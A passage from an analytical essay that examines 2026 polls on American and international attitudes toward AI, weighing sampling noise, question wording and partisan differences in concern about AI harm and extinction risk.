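| More concerned than excited about AI, ages 18 to 29 (Pew) | 31%, 2021 | 55%, June 2026 |
| AI is having a negative impact on society (Reuters/Ipsos) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, liberals (YouGov) | 42%, 2023 | 61%, September 2026 |
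| Concerned that AI will end humanity, conservatives (YouGov) | 45%, 2023 | 44%, September 2026 |

The first two rows come from Birnbaum (2026), in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm*, and the third from trend tables by the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). Opinion of AI was already worsening before the attack on Hugging Face and before anyone had heard of Coxon. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good rose by an average of one percentage point a month.

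Of these polls, only the Reuters/Ipsos one, described in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, has readings from shortly before and after the resignation. The share who saw a negative impact rose by three points, to its highest level since pollsters first asked the question in March. But the September poll had 1,277 respondents, and if the August poll was about as large, chance alone would more than 10% of the time produce a gap of three points or more. The rise may be real, but it could also be noise or a continuation of the earlier trend.

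So an event that dominated the news for two weeks hardly moved this measure, even though 69 percent said they had followed the news that AI companies were calling for a slowdown. Some may have already made up their minds about AI. Others may have become more worried about its future, but the question was about whether it is harming society now.

The other polls that autumn have no earlier wave to compare with, and their results depend heavily on the wording. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll by Ipsos for ABC News and the *Washington Post* in which 57 percent called AI bad for society. A few weeks earlier, in September, Ipsos had found only 39 percent who saw a negative impact. Public opinion probably didn't sour by 18 points that quickly. About half of the September respondents were unsure, didn't answer or gave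 some other non-committal reply, while in October nearly everyone chose between good and bad.

Three polls on extinction may describe much the same public, although their figures also look inconsistent at first. In the October poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of extinction. In a poll for Politico on 13 to 15 September, 63 percent saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. But the Politico figure includes 26 percent who called the risk moderate. The other 37 percent called it significant or thought disaster almost certain, which is close to the 33 percent in October.

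Even then, extinction was not what worried people most. In the October poll, 73 percent saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, and 65 percent saw a high risk that it would eliminate many jobs.

In the October poll described in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), 64 percent said AI was moving too fast and 8 percent said it was moving too slowly. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people wanted to stop it completely, because most thought the United States had to compete and hoped for medical breakthroughs.

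### The event, the messenger or the news?

The polls can't isolate the effect of Coxon's resignation. Between the August Reuters/Ipsos poll and the September poll, Coxon resigned, Pachocki and Amodei called for slower progress, and OpenAI announced its mathematical result. Even if the three-point change is real, any of these events could have caused it. Comparing the two polls also can't show how the attack on Hugging Face affected opinion, because the attack came before the August poll.

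Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) adds a little evidence about messengers. It describes an earlier round in which researchers told people to worry about catastrophic risks because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. People supported the six policies in the test whether or not they worried about catastrophe, so campaigners may not need to frighten conservatives to win their support.

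YouGov's series shows the same divide. Concern about the end of humanity has risen by 19 points among liberals since 2023 and stayed flat among conservatives. Liberals may be more willing to believe the people giving the warnings. They may also be reacting against President Trump, who has called the warnings a "hoax", and his supporters may be following his lead. The series covers more than three years, so most of the change could have come before September.

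Democrats and Republicans already differed that spring. In YouGov's March survey about "a technology", 46 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans were concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in late September, 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious. The two questions are too different to show that the gap grew from 9 points to 24. In the Politico poll, the parties were only about 11 points apart on whether AI posed at least a moderate risk to humanity.

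American politics also can't explain why people elsewhere gave similar answers. The same pollsters questioned adults in Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian news report. In those five countries and the United States, more than half saw at least a moderate risk, and between 45 and 51 percent wanted a pause. The common cause might be news coverage, since foreign newspapers had also reported the American warnings. But without an earlier poll, we don't know whether these people had become more worried or had felt this way for years.

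Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't wouldn't show what effect the news had, because people who were already worried probably paid more attention to it. An experiment could do better by giving everyone the same warning but randomly attributing it to a researcher who had resigned, a chief executive or a university professor. Some participants would first learn about the attack on Hugging Face. This would separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the event, but it wouldn't reproduce two weeks in which everyone was talking about both.

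None of these results shows whether people now expect advanced AI sooner, the possibility Maria wants Tom to consider, how AI ranks against rents or health care when they vote, or whether they changed their plans. Someone can think AI is bad for society and want a pause, yet still believe it won't do most office work for decades. A reader commented on the gap between belief and voting under *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, a post about an earlier poll on extinction. The reader pointed out that over half of young people in one survey thought climate change had doomed humanity, yet Europe's green parties had not surged.

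Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press in October that his greatest concern about AI was losing jobs, including his own. "I really don't have anything I can do to control it," he said. He can already picture driverless trucks running on the motorway day and night, so a more vivid scenario is unlikely to help him, but he might be interested in a training course he could finish before the trucks arrive.
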